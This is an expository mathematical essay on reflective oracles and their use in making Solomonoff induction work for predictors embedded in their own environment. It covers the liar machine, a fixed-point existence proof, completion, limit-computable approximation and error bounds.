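Solomonoff's predictor needs the next bit from every program it uses as a hypothesis, but some programs hang before they produce one. A halting oracle, a device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts, can identify these programs only in worlds that don't contain the predictor. This is because a predictor that uses a halting oracle is no longer an ordinary program (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015, *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*).

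A better halting oracle cannot solve the problem, because no oracle can decide halting for every program that calls it. Suppose an oracle H could. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can refer to its own code, so one could write a program that runs H on its own code, loops forever if H answers that it halts, and halts if H answers that it doesn't. Either answer would then be wrong, which contradicts the assumption about H.

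A weaker requirement is that the oracle return a program's output if the program halts, and anything at all if it doesn't. The program above then no longer causes a contradiction, but a program that queries the oracle for its own output and prints the opposite still does. This program always halts, so the oracle would have to return its actual output, but that output always differs from the oracle's answer.

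Matching Pennies has the same structure. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent. Game theory avoids this by letting the players randomise. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) lets the oracle randomise instead.

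### The reflective condition

Machines here are programs that can flip coins and call an oracle O. A query consists of a machine T, an input string x and a threshold p, a fraction between 0 and 1. The question is roughly whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, possibly at random. Calls are independent, even on the same query, so the probabilities O(T, x, p) of answering 1 fully describe the oracle's behaviour.

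Let $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ be the probability that T outputs a 1 on input x when its calls go to O, and define $\lambda_T^O(0\mid x)$ in the same way. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call O reflective if every query satisfies two conditions:

$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$\lambda_T^O(0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=0$$

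The probabilities on the left depend on O, because T may call O. The conditions therefore require O's answers to be correct about machines that receive those same answers when they call O.

If T always outputs a bit, the second condition applies whenever the probability that T outputs 1 is below p. The oracle must therefore answer 1 when p is below that probability and 0 when p is above it. It may randomise only when the two are equal.

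The oracle has more freedom when the machine may hang. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and hangs with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for p below 0.3 and 0 for p above 0.5. Between these values any answer is allowed, which amounts to choosing how much of the 0.2 probability of hanging to count as 1s. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition with a single cutoff q, which can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 in this example. The oracle answers 1 for p below q and 0 for p above q, and may randomise only when p equals q.

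### The liar machine

The liar machine L takes no input. It queries the oracle with (L, 1/2) to find out whether L is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − a and 0 with probability a.

- If a is below 1/2, L outputs a 1 more than half the time. The first condition then requires a = 1, a contradiction.
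- If a is above 1/2, L outputs a 0 more than half the time. The second condition then requires a = 0, also a contradiction.
- If a is exactly 1/2, L outputs each bit half the time. Neither condition applies, so there is no contradiction.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip, as Leike and colleagues point out. If the liar machine uses a threshold of 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives a = 0.7, and the machine outputs 1 exactly 30 per cent of the time.

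Despite the random answer, another program can find L's output probability to any accuracy by querying the oracle at other thresholds. For example, the oracle must answer 1 at a threshold of 0.49 and 0 at 0.51.

A liar machine could instead call the oracle a thousand times and output the opposite of the majority answer, flipping a coin if there is a tie. Its probability of outputting a 1 drops steeply but continuously as a passes 1/2, and is 1/2 when a is 1/2. A machine makes only finitely many calls before it gives an output, so it cannot react to an exact value of a. Logical inductors rely on a similar restriction, since traders must respond continuously to prices.

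### The existence proof

Machines can ask about machines that ask about further machines without end, so a proof has to find consistent answers to all queries at once. Fallenstein and colleagues do this with a fixed-point argument:

1. Treat a machine and the current contents of its memory, including any input, as one object. After one step of computation, M has then become another machine N.
2. Guess a number eval(M) for every machine, which stands for the probability that M outputs a 1. Also guess a number query(M, p) for every machine and threshold, which stands for the probability that the oracle answers 1. All these numbers are between 0 and 1.
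3. Update eval(M) by looking one step ahead. If M becomes N, the new value is eval(N). If M flips a fair coin and becomes N or N′, it is the average of eval(N) and eval(N′). If M calls the oracle and becomes N′ after a 1 and N after a 0, it is r·eval(N′) + (1 − r)·eval(N), where r is the guessed probability of a 1. If M stops with output 0 or 1, it is that output.
4. Update query(M, p) to 1 if eval(M) is above p and to 0 if it is below p. If they are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
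5. Find a collection of guesses that is an allowed update of itself.

A collection of this kind defines a reflective oracle. By induction on t, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs a 1 within t steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs a 0 within t steps. Letting t grow gives

$$\lambda_M^O(1)\;\le\;\mathrm{eval}(M)\;\le\;1-\lambda_M^O(0)$$

If M outputs 1 with probability above p, then eval(M) is above p, so the oracle answers 1. If M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, then eval(M) is below p, so the oracle answers 0.

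Step 5 uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. This theorem extends Brouwer's theorem, which logical induction uses to set prices, to updates that allow more than one result. Each hypothesis of Kakutani's theorem rules out a way in which a fixed point could fail to exist.

The set of all guesses must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two guesses is also a guess. This excludes shapes with holes, such as a circle, where a quarter turn moves every point. A quarter turn of a disc leaves the centre in place. The set must also be compact, which prevents guesses from drifting off without a limit in the set. The real line is not compact, and adding 1 to every number on it leaves none unchanged. Here each guessed value is between 0 and 1, endpoints included, and Tychonoff's theorem extends compactness to infinitely many values.

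The proof needs randomisation because the allowed updates of any guess must form a nonempty convex set. If the oracle could answer only with certainty, the allowed values when eval(M) equals p would be just 0 and 1, and the value that the liar machine needs would be missing.

Finally, the update must have a closed graph. If a sequence of guesses converges, and allowed updates of those guesses also converge, then the limit of the updates must be an allowed update of the limit of the guesses. The rules for eval satisfy this condition because each only adds and multiplies a few numbers. For query, if eval(M) is above p in the limit, it is above p from some point in the sequence onwards, so the updates equal 1 from that point and their limit is 1. If eval(M) equals p in the limit, every value is allowed. In a comment on Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015), Cole Wyeth notes that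 checking sequences is enough only because the space is metrizable, which holds here since there are countably many machines and thresholds.

The closed graph depends on the rule constraining eval only one step at a time. Suppose a machine M repeats one query until it gets the answer 1, and then outputs 1. If each call returns 1 with probability r, M is certain to finish when r is positive, however small, but never finishes when r is 0. Its true probability of outputting 1 therefore jumps from 1 to 0, and a rule that set eval(M) to that probability would not have a closed graph. The one-step rule requires only that eval(M) = r + (1 − r)·eval(M), which forces eval(M) to be 1 when r is positive and allows any value when r is 0. The proof therefore relies partly on the freedom to assign output to machines that never finish.

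### What choosing an oracle settles

The conditions usually leave more than one option. Here are four machines that involve the query "does this machine output a 1 with probability above 1/2?", with the probabilities a of the answer 1 that are consistent for each:

| What the machine does | Consistent values of a |
|---|---|
| Outputs the opposite of the answer | 1/2 |
| Outputs the answer | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
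| Outputs a 1 if the answer is 0, and hangs if it is 1 | anything from 1/2 to 1 |
| Hangs without calling the oracle | anything from 0 to 1 |

The second machine always halts, but its output depends on which reflective oracle it uses. With one oracle it always outputs a 1, and with another it never does.

We can choose these values separately for unrelated groups of machines. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that we can fix the answers to any set of queries and still find an oracle that meets the reflective condition on all other queries. Wyeth and colleagues apply this to a group of machines whose queries are only about one another, so any consistent answers for the group are part of some reflective oracle.

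The oracle can therefore assign any output to a machine that hangs on every input, even an infinite list of which ordinary programs halt. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every probability measure on bit sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. No single oracle makes them all computable, since there are only countably many machines.

Choosing an oracle therefore sets a convention for programs that hang and selects one outcome wherever several are self-consistent. If the machines are players in a game, the choice also determines which equilibrium they play. In reply to a comment on *Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014), Fallenstein agreed that this question "gets outsourced to the oracle".

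All the machines in a world are assumed to share the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this strong assumption hard to justify for separate players, but sensible for an agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings. Some measures do not depend on the choice of oracle. If an ordinary program can compute a probability measure to any requested accuracy, then a single machine produces that measure whichever reflective oracle it uses. Whether any other measures have this property is an open question.

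### Completion

A reflective oracle can turn a machine that sometimes hangs into one that never does. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor give a procedure for a machine T and input x that starts with p = 1/2:

1. Call the oracle on (T, x, p) and flip a fair coin.
2. If the coin lands heads, output the oracle's answer and stop.
3. If it lands tails, use the answer to continue a binary search. After a 1 at p = 1/2, move p up to 3/4, and after a 0, move it down to 1/4. Halve the size of the move each time, and return to step 1.

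Suppose the oracle's cutoff for T on this input is 0.3. The search tries the thresholds 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.28125, and the answers are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, which are the first five binary digits of 0.3. The procedure outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. It therefore outputs a 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/32 + 1/64 + …, which is 0.3. It needs two oracle calls on average.

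This is called completion. The two output probabilities now add up to 1, and neither is smaller than it was for T. The machine's probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, for example, might become 0.4 and 0.6. Under the looser definition in Leike and colleagues, the oracle may randomise over a range of thresholds, so the search can end at different points. The completed probability is then the average end point.

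Completion deals with lost probability by producing another machine that calls the same oracle, whereas rescaling Solomonoff's mixture produces a predictor that no machine in the original class can compute. The new machine never has to run T, because the search uses only T's description. For a fixed oracle, the completed measures make up the reflective class, which contains a universal predictor for itself. Two machines with the same output probabilities may have different completed measures, because the oracle can fill in their missing probability differently.

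### Approximating an oracle

No reflective oracle is computable. Suppose a program could calculate the oracle's answer probabilities to any accuracy. We could then build a machine D that estimates, to within 1/3, the probability a that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether D outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. D outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Since D uses no randomness, it always outputs the same bit, so the reflective condition makes a exactly 0 or 1. The estimate is therefore on the same side of 1/2 as a, and D outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which contradicts the reflective condition.

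The fixed-point proof shows that reflective oracles exist but gives no way to find one. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit computable, using a program that works with partial oracles. Given a numbered list of all queries, a partial oracle at level $k$ gives answer probabilities for only the first $k$, each rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$.

To test a partial oracle, the program runs each machine in the first k queries for k steps and adds up the probabilities of its possible outputs. It stops a run if the machine calls the oracle on a query further down the list. It also slightly lowers the probability of each oracle answer to allow for rounding. The resulting estimates can therefore be too low but never too high. The partial oracle fails if these estimates already violate one of the two reflective conditions.

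The program then searches a tree of partial oracles. When a partial oracle passes at level k, the program looks for one at level k + 1 that also passes and changes each existing value by at most $2^{-k-1}$. If none exists, it goes back and tries another branch.

For example, suppose the liar machine's query is first in the list and the machine takes 20 steps to run. Below level 20 the test detects no output, so any value passes, and the program may have settled on 1. At level 20 the test finds that the machine almost always outputs 0, which contradicts this value. The permitted changes after level 1 add up to less than 1/2, so the program can't adjust the value from 1 to 1/2 gradually. It has to go back to the start and eventually try 1/2.

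The search succeeds in the limit for two reasons. A reflective oracle exists, and its rounded versions pass the test at every level, so the tree has an infinite branch. Each level also has only finitely many partial oracles, so the program can revise its choice there only finitely often. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* completes the proof by showing that the values on the final branch converge to a reflective oracle.

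Solomonoff's predictions for the next bit are at the same level of computability as a reflective oracle, so by this measure the oracle is no harder to approximate than the predictor it is meant to fix.

Limit computability also implies that no single machine can decide halting with every reflective oracle. Suppose one could. It would then work with the limit-computable oracle, and deciding halting would make it possible to tell when the estimates converging to that oracle's answers had stopped making large changes. A machine could therefore calculate the answers to within 1/3, and D could be built again, with the same contradiction. A particular reflective oracle may still encode the halting problem in the output it assigns to a machine that hangs.

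Wyeth and colleagues extend these results to machines that output one of several symbols, such as an agent's possible actions. The completed probabilities must then add up to 1. Suppose a machine outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and hangs with probability 0.4. If the oracle could assign the missing 0.4 separately for each symbol, the probabilities might become 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, which add up to 1.8. The extended definition therefore has a cutoff for each symbol and requires the cutoffs to add up to 1. The fixed-point argument still works, because lists of probabilities that add up to 1 form a convex and compact set. The tree search must also reject any partial oracle whose answers already force the cutoffs to add up to more or less than 1.

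### From truth predicates to machines

The idea of avoiding paradox with intermediate probabilities came from logic. Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences, since one could then write a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. The usual response is a hierarchy of languages, each of which defines truth for the one below, much like the hierarchy of halting oracles. In March 2013, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced an alternative by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Their language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol for its own probability assignment P. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, P satisfies the reflection schema

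$$a<P(\varphi)<b\;\Rightarrow\;P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1$$

where ⌜φ⌝ is the name of φ inside the language. If the probability of φ lies strictly between two fractions, P is certain that it does.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates the schema with a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is less than 0.3". If P(G) were below 0.3, the schema would make P assign probability 1 to this fact, and so to G. If P(G) were above 0.3, P would have to assign probability 0 to G. Both cases are contradictions, so P(G) is exactly 0.3. P assigns probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but only 0.3 to P(G) being below 0.3. As with the liar machine, the paradox disappears because P does not assign probability 1 to the exact value of P(G).

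Christiano brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop, where the group spent most of its time proving that successive versions could not work. A version that seemed to work emerged a day after the workshop was due to end. The group hoped to design systems that could trust successors that use mathematics as strong as their own. Löb's theorem makes this difficult for systems that rely on proof. The result did not achieve this goal, and its proof, which also uses Kakutani's theorem, gives no way to compute P. *Logical Induction* later gave an approximate version of the schema for computable prices.

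*How to express self-referential probability* handles such sentences differently, by adapting the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. The resulting theory may establish only that a sentence's probability is at least 0 and at most 1.

In November 2014, Fallenstein adapted Christiano's principle to model agents that reason about equally powerful agents. The new predicate compares two sentences that cannot both be true, such as "action A is better than action B" and "action B is better than action A". Its value is 0 if the first is true and 1 if the second is true, and may be anything if neither is. An agent that picks B with this probability always takes a best action. The principle applies only if a true sentence in the pair would stay true under small enough changes to the predicate's values.

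Christiano replied that few people would follow this in the language of set theory, and suggested using machines instead. He had discussed such an oracle with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out the details with Jessica Taylor that April. His oracle returned an estimate of a machine's output probability, which Fallenstein changed to a yes-or-no answer comparing that probability with a threshold. According to jessicata, Fallenstein's first version for machines always answered 0 about any program that might fail to halt with some oracle, which made it complicated to define a version of Solomonoff induction.

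*Multibit reflective oracles*, from January 2015, removed this rule and allowed questions about whole strings, such as whether a machine's output starts with 101 with probability above p. The oracle answers as if every machine produced an endless stream of bits, filling in the missing output of any machine that stops. This makes it easy to define a universal mixture, since a single machine can draw a random program and run it.

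The oracle doesn't need to answer questions about whole strings. Marcello had already shown how to build a multi-bit oracle from a single-bit one, but the construction needed three tricks. *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* has a simpler solution, in which each machine takes the bits so far as input and outputs only the next bit. The oracle then provides the probability of each bit given the earlier ones, and the product of these is the probability of the string. For example, the probability of 101 is the probability that the first bit is 1, times the probability of a 0 after 1, times the probability of a 1 after 10.

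## Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle

A reflective oracle makes it possible to run Solomonoff induction over all machines that read the bits so far and output the next one. Each machine is a hypothesis, and some use the predictor's own forecasts. In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues presented a construction that needs only coin flips and oracle calls.

### Sampling a hypothesis

To predict the bit that follows a history x, the predictor does the following:

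1. Draw a machine T at random, with shorter machines more likely.
2. Replace T with its completion N, which asks the oracle about T instead of running it, and so always outputs a bit.
3. Accept N with probability N(x), the probability that N would have produced the history. Otherwise go back to step 1.
4. Run N on x and output the result.

The predictor can carry out step 3 without calculating N(x). It runs N on the empty string, then on the first bit of x, then on the first two bits, and so on, and accepts N only if every output matches the next bit of x. This happens with probability exactly N(x).

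The forecast ξ(1|x) is the probability that the whole procedure outputs a 1. If $w_N$ is the probability of drawing N, a single round draws and accepts N with probability $w_N N(x)$, so

$$\xi(1\mid x)=\frac{\sum_N w_N\,N(x)\,N(1\mid x)}{\sum_N w_N\,N(x)}=\frac{\xi(x1)}{\xi(x)},\qquad \xi(x)=\sum_N w_N\,N(x)$$

This is exactly the Bayesian forecast from a universal mixture. Suppose there are only two machines, one that always outputs 1, with weight 1/4, and one that flips a fair coin, with weight 3/4. After the history 111, a round accepts the first machine with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4 × 1/8 = 3/32. An accepted machine is therefore the first one with probability 8/11, and the forecast for another 1 is 8/11 + 3/11 × 1/2, or about 0.86.

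The procedure needs 1/ξ(x) rounds on average, which is about three in this example but roughly $10^{30}$ for a history of 100 patternless bits. It still finishes with probability 1, because the hypotheses always include the fair coin, which gives every history a positive probability. The predictor is therefore a machine P with access to the oracle, and it outputs a bit with probability 1.

Other machines can query the oracle about P, and P may draw one of them in step 1. Suppose it draws a machine T that needs P's forecast for the same history P is working on. If P and T ran each other, neither would finish. The completion avoids this by only querying the oracle about T, and the reflective condition guarantees that the answers about T and P are consistent.

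### Membership in its own class

For a fixed oracle O, the reflective class contains the completed measure of every machine with access to O, so a list of the machines is also a list of the hypotheses. No program can list the ordinary computable measures, because a weighted average of the list would be a computable predictor that learns all of them, which Putnam's argument rules out. Solomonoff addressed this by including semimeasures, but the resulting mixture's forecasts are harder to compute than its components, a problem that completion avoids.

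The predictor dominates the class because step 1 draws each member ν with some probability $w_\nu$, so ξ(x) is at least $w_\nu\nu(x)$ for every string x. The predictor also belongs to the class, because P always outputs a bit. The oracle therefore has no missing probability to assign, and completing P leaves its forecasts unchanged.

Any machine with the reflective oracle can approximate ξ(1|x) to any accuracy by binary search and use the result to choose its output, whereas the hypotheses in Solomonoff's class cannot calculate M's forecasts.

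No deterministic oracle can achieve this. Damini Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* considers the mixture of all semimeasures that machines with a deterministic oracle A can approximate from below. The mixture's forecasts are limit computable for machines with A, but not computable. With a stronger deterministic oracle, the same gap appears one level up.

### Weights from description length

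The sampling procedure works only with computable weights, because step 1 needs a program that draws machines with exactly the right probabilities. A comment on *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that this excludes Solomonoff's usual weights $2^{-K}$, which a program can only approximate from below.

If machines were drawn by feeding coin flips to a universal computer and treating its output as the description of a machine, the computer would sometimes hang, and the prediction would never finish. If a round hangs with probability h and accepts a machine with probability a, the prediction finishes with probability a/(a + h). When both are 0.1, this is one half. After another 30 unpredictable bits, a is about a billion times smaller, and the chance of finishing is about one in a billion. The oracle would then fill in almost the entire forecast arbitrarily.

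Leike and colleagues proposed a construction that avoids this, and Wyeth and colleagues gave the detailed proof. It uses a machine Q that can refer to its own description. After history x, Q outputs bit b with probability

$$\lambda_Q(b\mid x)=\frac{\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(xb)}{\overline{Q}(x)}$$

where $\overline{Q}$ is the completion of Q. Estimates of the numerator rise as better estimates of the weights arrive. In ordinary Solomonoff induction the denominator rises too, so the estimated ratio can go up or down. Here the denominator is Q's own completed probability for the history, which Q can find to any accuracy by asking the oracle about itself. Q can therefore approximate the ratio from below, and this is enough for sampling. It picks a random point between 0 and 1, gives each bit a growing share of that interval as the estimates rise, and outputs the bit whose share first covers the point.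 If neither share ever does, Q hangs.

The definition is not circular, because $\overline{Q}(x)$ depends only on Q's forecasts after shorter histories. Completion never lowers a probability, so

$$\overline{Q}(xb)=\overline{Q}(x)\,\overline{Q}(b\mid x)\;\ge\;\overline{Q}(x)\,\lambda_Q(b\mid x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(xb)$$

The completed predictor therefore dominates the whole class, and it belongs to the class by definition. It may not be an exact Bayesian mixture, because the weights $2^{-K}$ sum to less than 1 and the oracle determines how the remainder is assigned. From here on, ξ denotes the completed predictor.

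*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that computable weights would be enough to make the forecasts converge, and that the harder construction is used to keep Solomonoff's preference for short descriptions. Computable weights can come close to that preference, though. Suppose we choose a length n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), draw n random bits, and let the hypothesis itself decode them into a machine, with completion handling the case where the decoding hangs. The weight of a hypothesis with a 100-bit description is then lower than its Solomonoff weight by about 13 bits, plus a constant.

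### The error bound

Solomonoff's error bound follows from dominance by the same steps as before, without the need to rescale. If μ is any member of the reflective class, ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is at most K(μ) ln 2 for every string x, and therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\xi(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of a machine whose completion is μ. The formula looks the same, but μ can now be a world that contains the predictor, or several copies of it. The predictor's probabilities for the entire remaining future also converge to those of μ with probability 1, by a theorem called merging of opinions.

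The bound depends on the oracle through K. Suppose a 20-bit program always hangs, and the oracle completes its output into a sequence that no computer could generate. This sequence then gets a weight of about one in a million. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* objects that the oracle influences the mixture in a way unrelated to the hypotheses' complexity.

It offers an alternative oracle that answers questions only about the mixture's own forecasts, such as whether the probability of a 1 after history h is above p. This oracle assigns no output to programs that hang, so the mixture remains a semimeasure. But the construction must limit how often a machine can call the oracle, and agents built on it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Each such oracle also works for only one choice of weights, whereas a single reflective oracle supports predictors with different weights.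 It is unclear whether a given choice of weights allows more than one such predictor.

The objection is right about what "simple" means for the reflective predictor, but it matters less for how well the predictor learns. Arbitrary completions can add strange hypotheses to the mixture, but they cannot take weight from any other hypothesis. The bound for a computable environment therefore holds however the oracle completes programs that hang.

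### An environment that contradicts the forecast

The reflective counterpart of Putnam's hostile environment is a machine E that asks the oracle whether P outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 after the current history. E outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Because E always outputs a bit, it belongs to the reflective class, and the error bound applies to it.

Whenever the forecast differs from 1/2, the oracle's answer is certain, so E always outputs the bit with the lower forecast probability, and the forecast is wrong by more than 1/2. If E has a description of 100 bits, the expected number of such errors is under 139, as for Solomonoff's predictor. Fallenstein and colleagues give 1/2 as the solution, and the bound implies that, with probability 1, the forecast equals 1/2 exactly at every step from some point on.

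A small calculation shows how an exact tie can arise. Suppose E has 10 per cent of the predictor's weight. For simplicity, suppose also that the other hypotheses do not depend on P and together give a 1 a probability of 0.9. Whatever E does, the predictor's probability of a 1 is at least 0.81. The oracle must therefore answer that this probability is above 1/2, and E outputs a 0. E gave this bit a probability of 1 and the mixture gave it 0.19, so E's share of the weight rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 53 per cent.

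Suppose the others give a 1 a probability of 0.9 again. If E were certain to output a 0, the forecast would be 0.43, and E would output a 1. If E were certain to output a 1, the forecast would be 0.95, and E would output a 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.86. E then outputs a 1 with probability 0.14, and the forecast is exactly 1/2. As the predictor learns, the error bound forces E's own probability of outputting a 1 towards 1/2 as well.

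Putnam's argument still shows that there are sequences the predictor cannot learn. One is the sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or 1 if there is a tie. The predictor gives each bit of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so the sequence lies outside the reflective class, by the same dominance argument that shows M is not computable. A machine generating the sequence would have to distinguish exact ties from near ties, which no finite number of oracle calls can always do.

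### Recovering the hypotheses from the forecasts

A machine with the oracle can estimate the predictor's forecasts, so any computable way of revising them gives another hypothesis in the reflective class. Kusum asks whether, conversely, someone who knew only the forecasts could compute every hypothesis in the class.

Dominance alone does not guarantee this. Take any predictor ρ that gives every string a positive probability, and an infinite bit sequence u that no program can compute from ρ's forecasts. Define a new predictor that matches ρ except after histories of n − 1 ones followed by a zero. There, it doubles ρ's odds of a 1 if the n-th bit of u is 1, and halves them if it is 0. Any sequence passes through at most one of these histories, the one that ends with its first 0, so the new predictor's probability for any string is between half and twice ρ's. The two predict almost equally well,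 but a program could compute u by comparing their forecasts, so the new predictor is not computable from ρ.

Kusum uses the same histories to prove that some predictor does allow the recovery. Number all pairs of a machine e and a history σ, and let $p_e(\sigma)$ be the probability that the completion of e gives to a 1 after σ. If the pair has number n, change the forecast after n − 1 ones and a zero to

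$$\hat\xi(1\mid 1^{n-1}0)=\tfrac13+\tfrac13\,p_e(\sigma)$$

and leave all other forecasts as they are. Multiplying the forecast by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers $p_e(\sigma)$. For example, if pair number 40 has a probability of 0.6, the forecast after 39 ones and a zero is about 0.533.

A machine with the oracle can compute the new forecasts, so $\hat\xi$ belongs to the class. At a changed history, $\hat\xi$ assigns each bit a probability of at least 1/3, which is at least a third of the probability ξ assigned it. Any sequence contains at most one changed history, so $\hat\xi(x)\ge\tfrac13\xi(x)$ for every string x. Therefore $\hat\xi$ also dominates the class, and the change adds at most 1.6 bits to the total log loss on any infinite sequence. The hypotheses computable from the forecasts of $\hat\xi$ are exactly the members of the reflective class.

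Describing a hypothesis using these forecasts also takes the same number of bits, up to a constant, as describing it as a machine with the oracle. The same is true for any other dominant predictor whose forecasts let one compute exactly this class.

The result has limited practical use. The changed forecasts work as a lookup table, and an observer who sees only the forecasts along the actual sequence reads at most one entry. To recover a whole hypothesis, the observer would also need the forecasts for histories that never occur. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* leaves open whether the original predictor ξ already has the property, and whether any dominant member of the class lacks it. The example with u does not settle the second question, because the altered predictor may fall outside the class.

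### How computable the predictor is

Wyeth and colleagues show that, for a suitable oracle, the reflective predictor's forecasts are limit computable, like those of Solomonoff's M. Including the predictor among its own hypotheses therefore need not make its forecasts any less computable.

An algorithm can no longer approximate the reflective predictor's probabilities for strings from below. The probabilities for all strings of a given length add up to 1, so if an algorithm could do this, its rising estimates for the other strings would also bound each string's probability from above. The predictor would then be computable, which Putnam's argument rules out.

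In August 2026, Wyeth described a third option in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*. An anytime algorithm approaches its answer in the limit, and this one mixes only the ordinary computable probability measures. No program can list these measures directly, so the algorithm turns every program into one of them, in stages. At each stage, it runs the program longer to get more estimates of string probabilities, checks that they are consistent with a probability measure, and uses a fixed rule to choose a measure that fits them. If the program computes a measure, the choices converge to that measure. If the program hangs or its estimates become inconsistent, no further estimates count, and the choice stays at some computable measure. The algorithm then averages all the resulting measures with weights that add up to 1.

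| Predictor | Probability of a string | Forecast of the next bit | Loses probability | Its hypotheses can use its forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's M | lower semicomputable | limit computable | yes | no |
| Mixture of the computable measures | limit computable | limit computable | no | no |
| Reflective predictor, with a suitable oracle | limit computable | limit computable | no | yes |

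Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that a mixture of this kind was not limit computable. Wyeth argues that the new mixture is a reasonable alternative to M, since learning depends on the forecasts, which are only limit computable in both cases. On some sequences, though, M's log loss is lower by an amount that grows without bound. The new mixture also doesn't remove the need for a reflective oracle. The mixture is not computable, so it is not one of the measures it mixes, and its guarantee does not cover an environment that consults its forecasts.

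## Rules that predict only some of the bits, and calibration

Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11 …, and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. A child would soon learn to predict the even bits. Solomonoff's error bound for his predictor M applies only if some computable environment generates the whole sequence. Such an environment exists if the odd bits are fair coin flips. If they come from a source that no program can describe, there is no such environment, and the bound does not show that M learns to predict the even bits, however simple their rule.

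Many learning tasks have this form. For example, a system learning to read handwriting sees an image, then the letter it represents, then another image, and so on. A simple rule may connect images to letters, but there is no reason to expect a simple rule for which image comes next. Hutter posed the general problem in 2004, and it remained unsolved for six years. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) found that M can fail to become sure of the even bits, whereas the rescaled version of M always succeeds.

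### How M stays unsure

The failure comes from the probability that M loses to programs that hang. Lattimore and colleagues first construct a string z after which M gives almost no probability to any further bit. They choose a number n, start with the empty string, and compute the rising estimates of M. Whenever the estimate for one of the string's two possible extensions exceeds $2^{-n}$, they extend the string with the other bit. Each step rules out an extension with probability above $2^{-n}$, so there are fewer than $2^n$ steps. When no more steps occur, the string is z, and M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most $2^{-n}$.

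M(z) itself is much larger. A short program containing n can carry out this process, print z bit by bit, and then search forever for another extension, so M(z) is at least $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. If n is 100, K(n) is about 14 bits, and the probability of any further bit after z is about $2^{-99}/2^{-14}=2^{-85}$, up to a constant factor.

Joining many such strings, with n growing fast enough to outweigh everything before, produces an infinite sequence along which M's total probability for the next bit repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 0. Lattimore and colleagues then write every bit twice, so that the sequence follows the rule. Any program that printed part of the original sequence and hung has a counterpart, longer by a fixed amount, that prints the doubled version up to the first copy of the last bit and then hangs. At infinitely many even positions, M therefore gives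 at least some fixed positive probability to the sequence ending, even though the rule has never failed.

M's probability for the wrong even bit tends to 0, while its probability for the right one stays above a positive constant but does not converge to 1. In the long run, M therefore still ranks the two possible bits correctly, which is enough for someone who needs only a best guess.

### Rescaling, and how fast it works

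Rescaling removes the lost probability, so only the probability of the wrong bit can keep the forecast below 1. We can bound that probability by looking at the programs that print the true history and then break the rule at step n. Because the rule is computable, we can monitor each program's output and stop it at the first violation. This turns each one into a program that prints one particular string and stops.

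The programs that print exactly x and stop have total weight about $2^{-K(x)}$, and changing the last bit of x changes K(x) by at most a constant. If x is the true string up to step n, the rescaled probability of the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times $2^{-K(x)}/M(x)$. This ratio tends to 0 along any infinite sequence, and its denominator M(x) also includes the weight of the programs that continue past x.

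For that last fact, Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished proof by Steffen Lempp and three co-authors. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version of the proof. They proved the stronger result that if one raises the ratio to any power above 1 and adds up the values along the sequence, the sum is finite.

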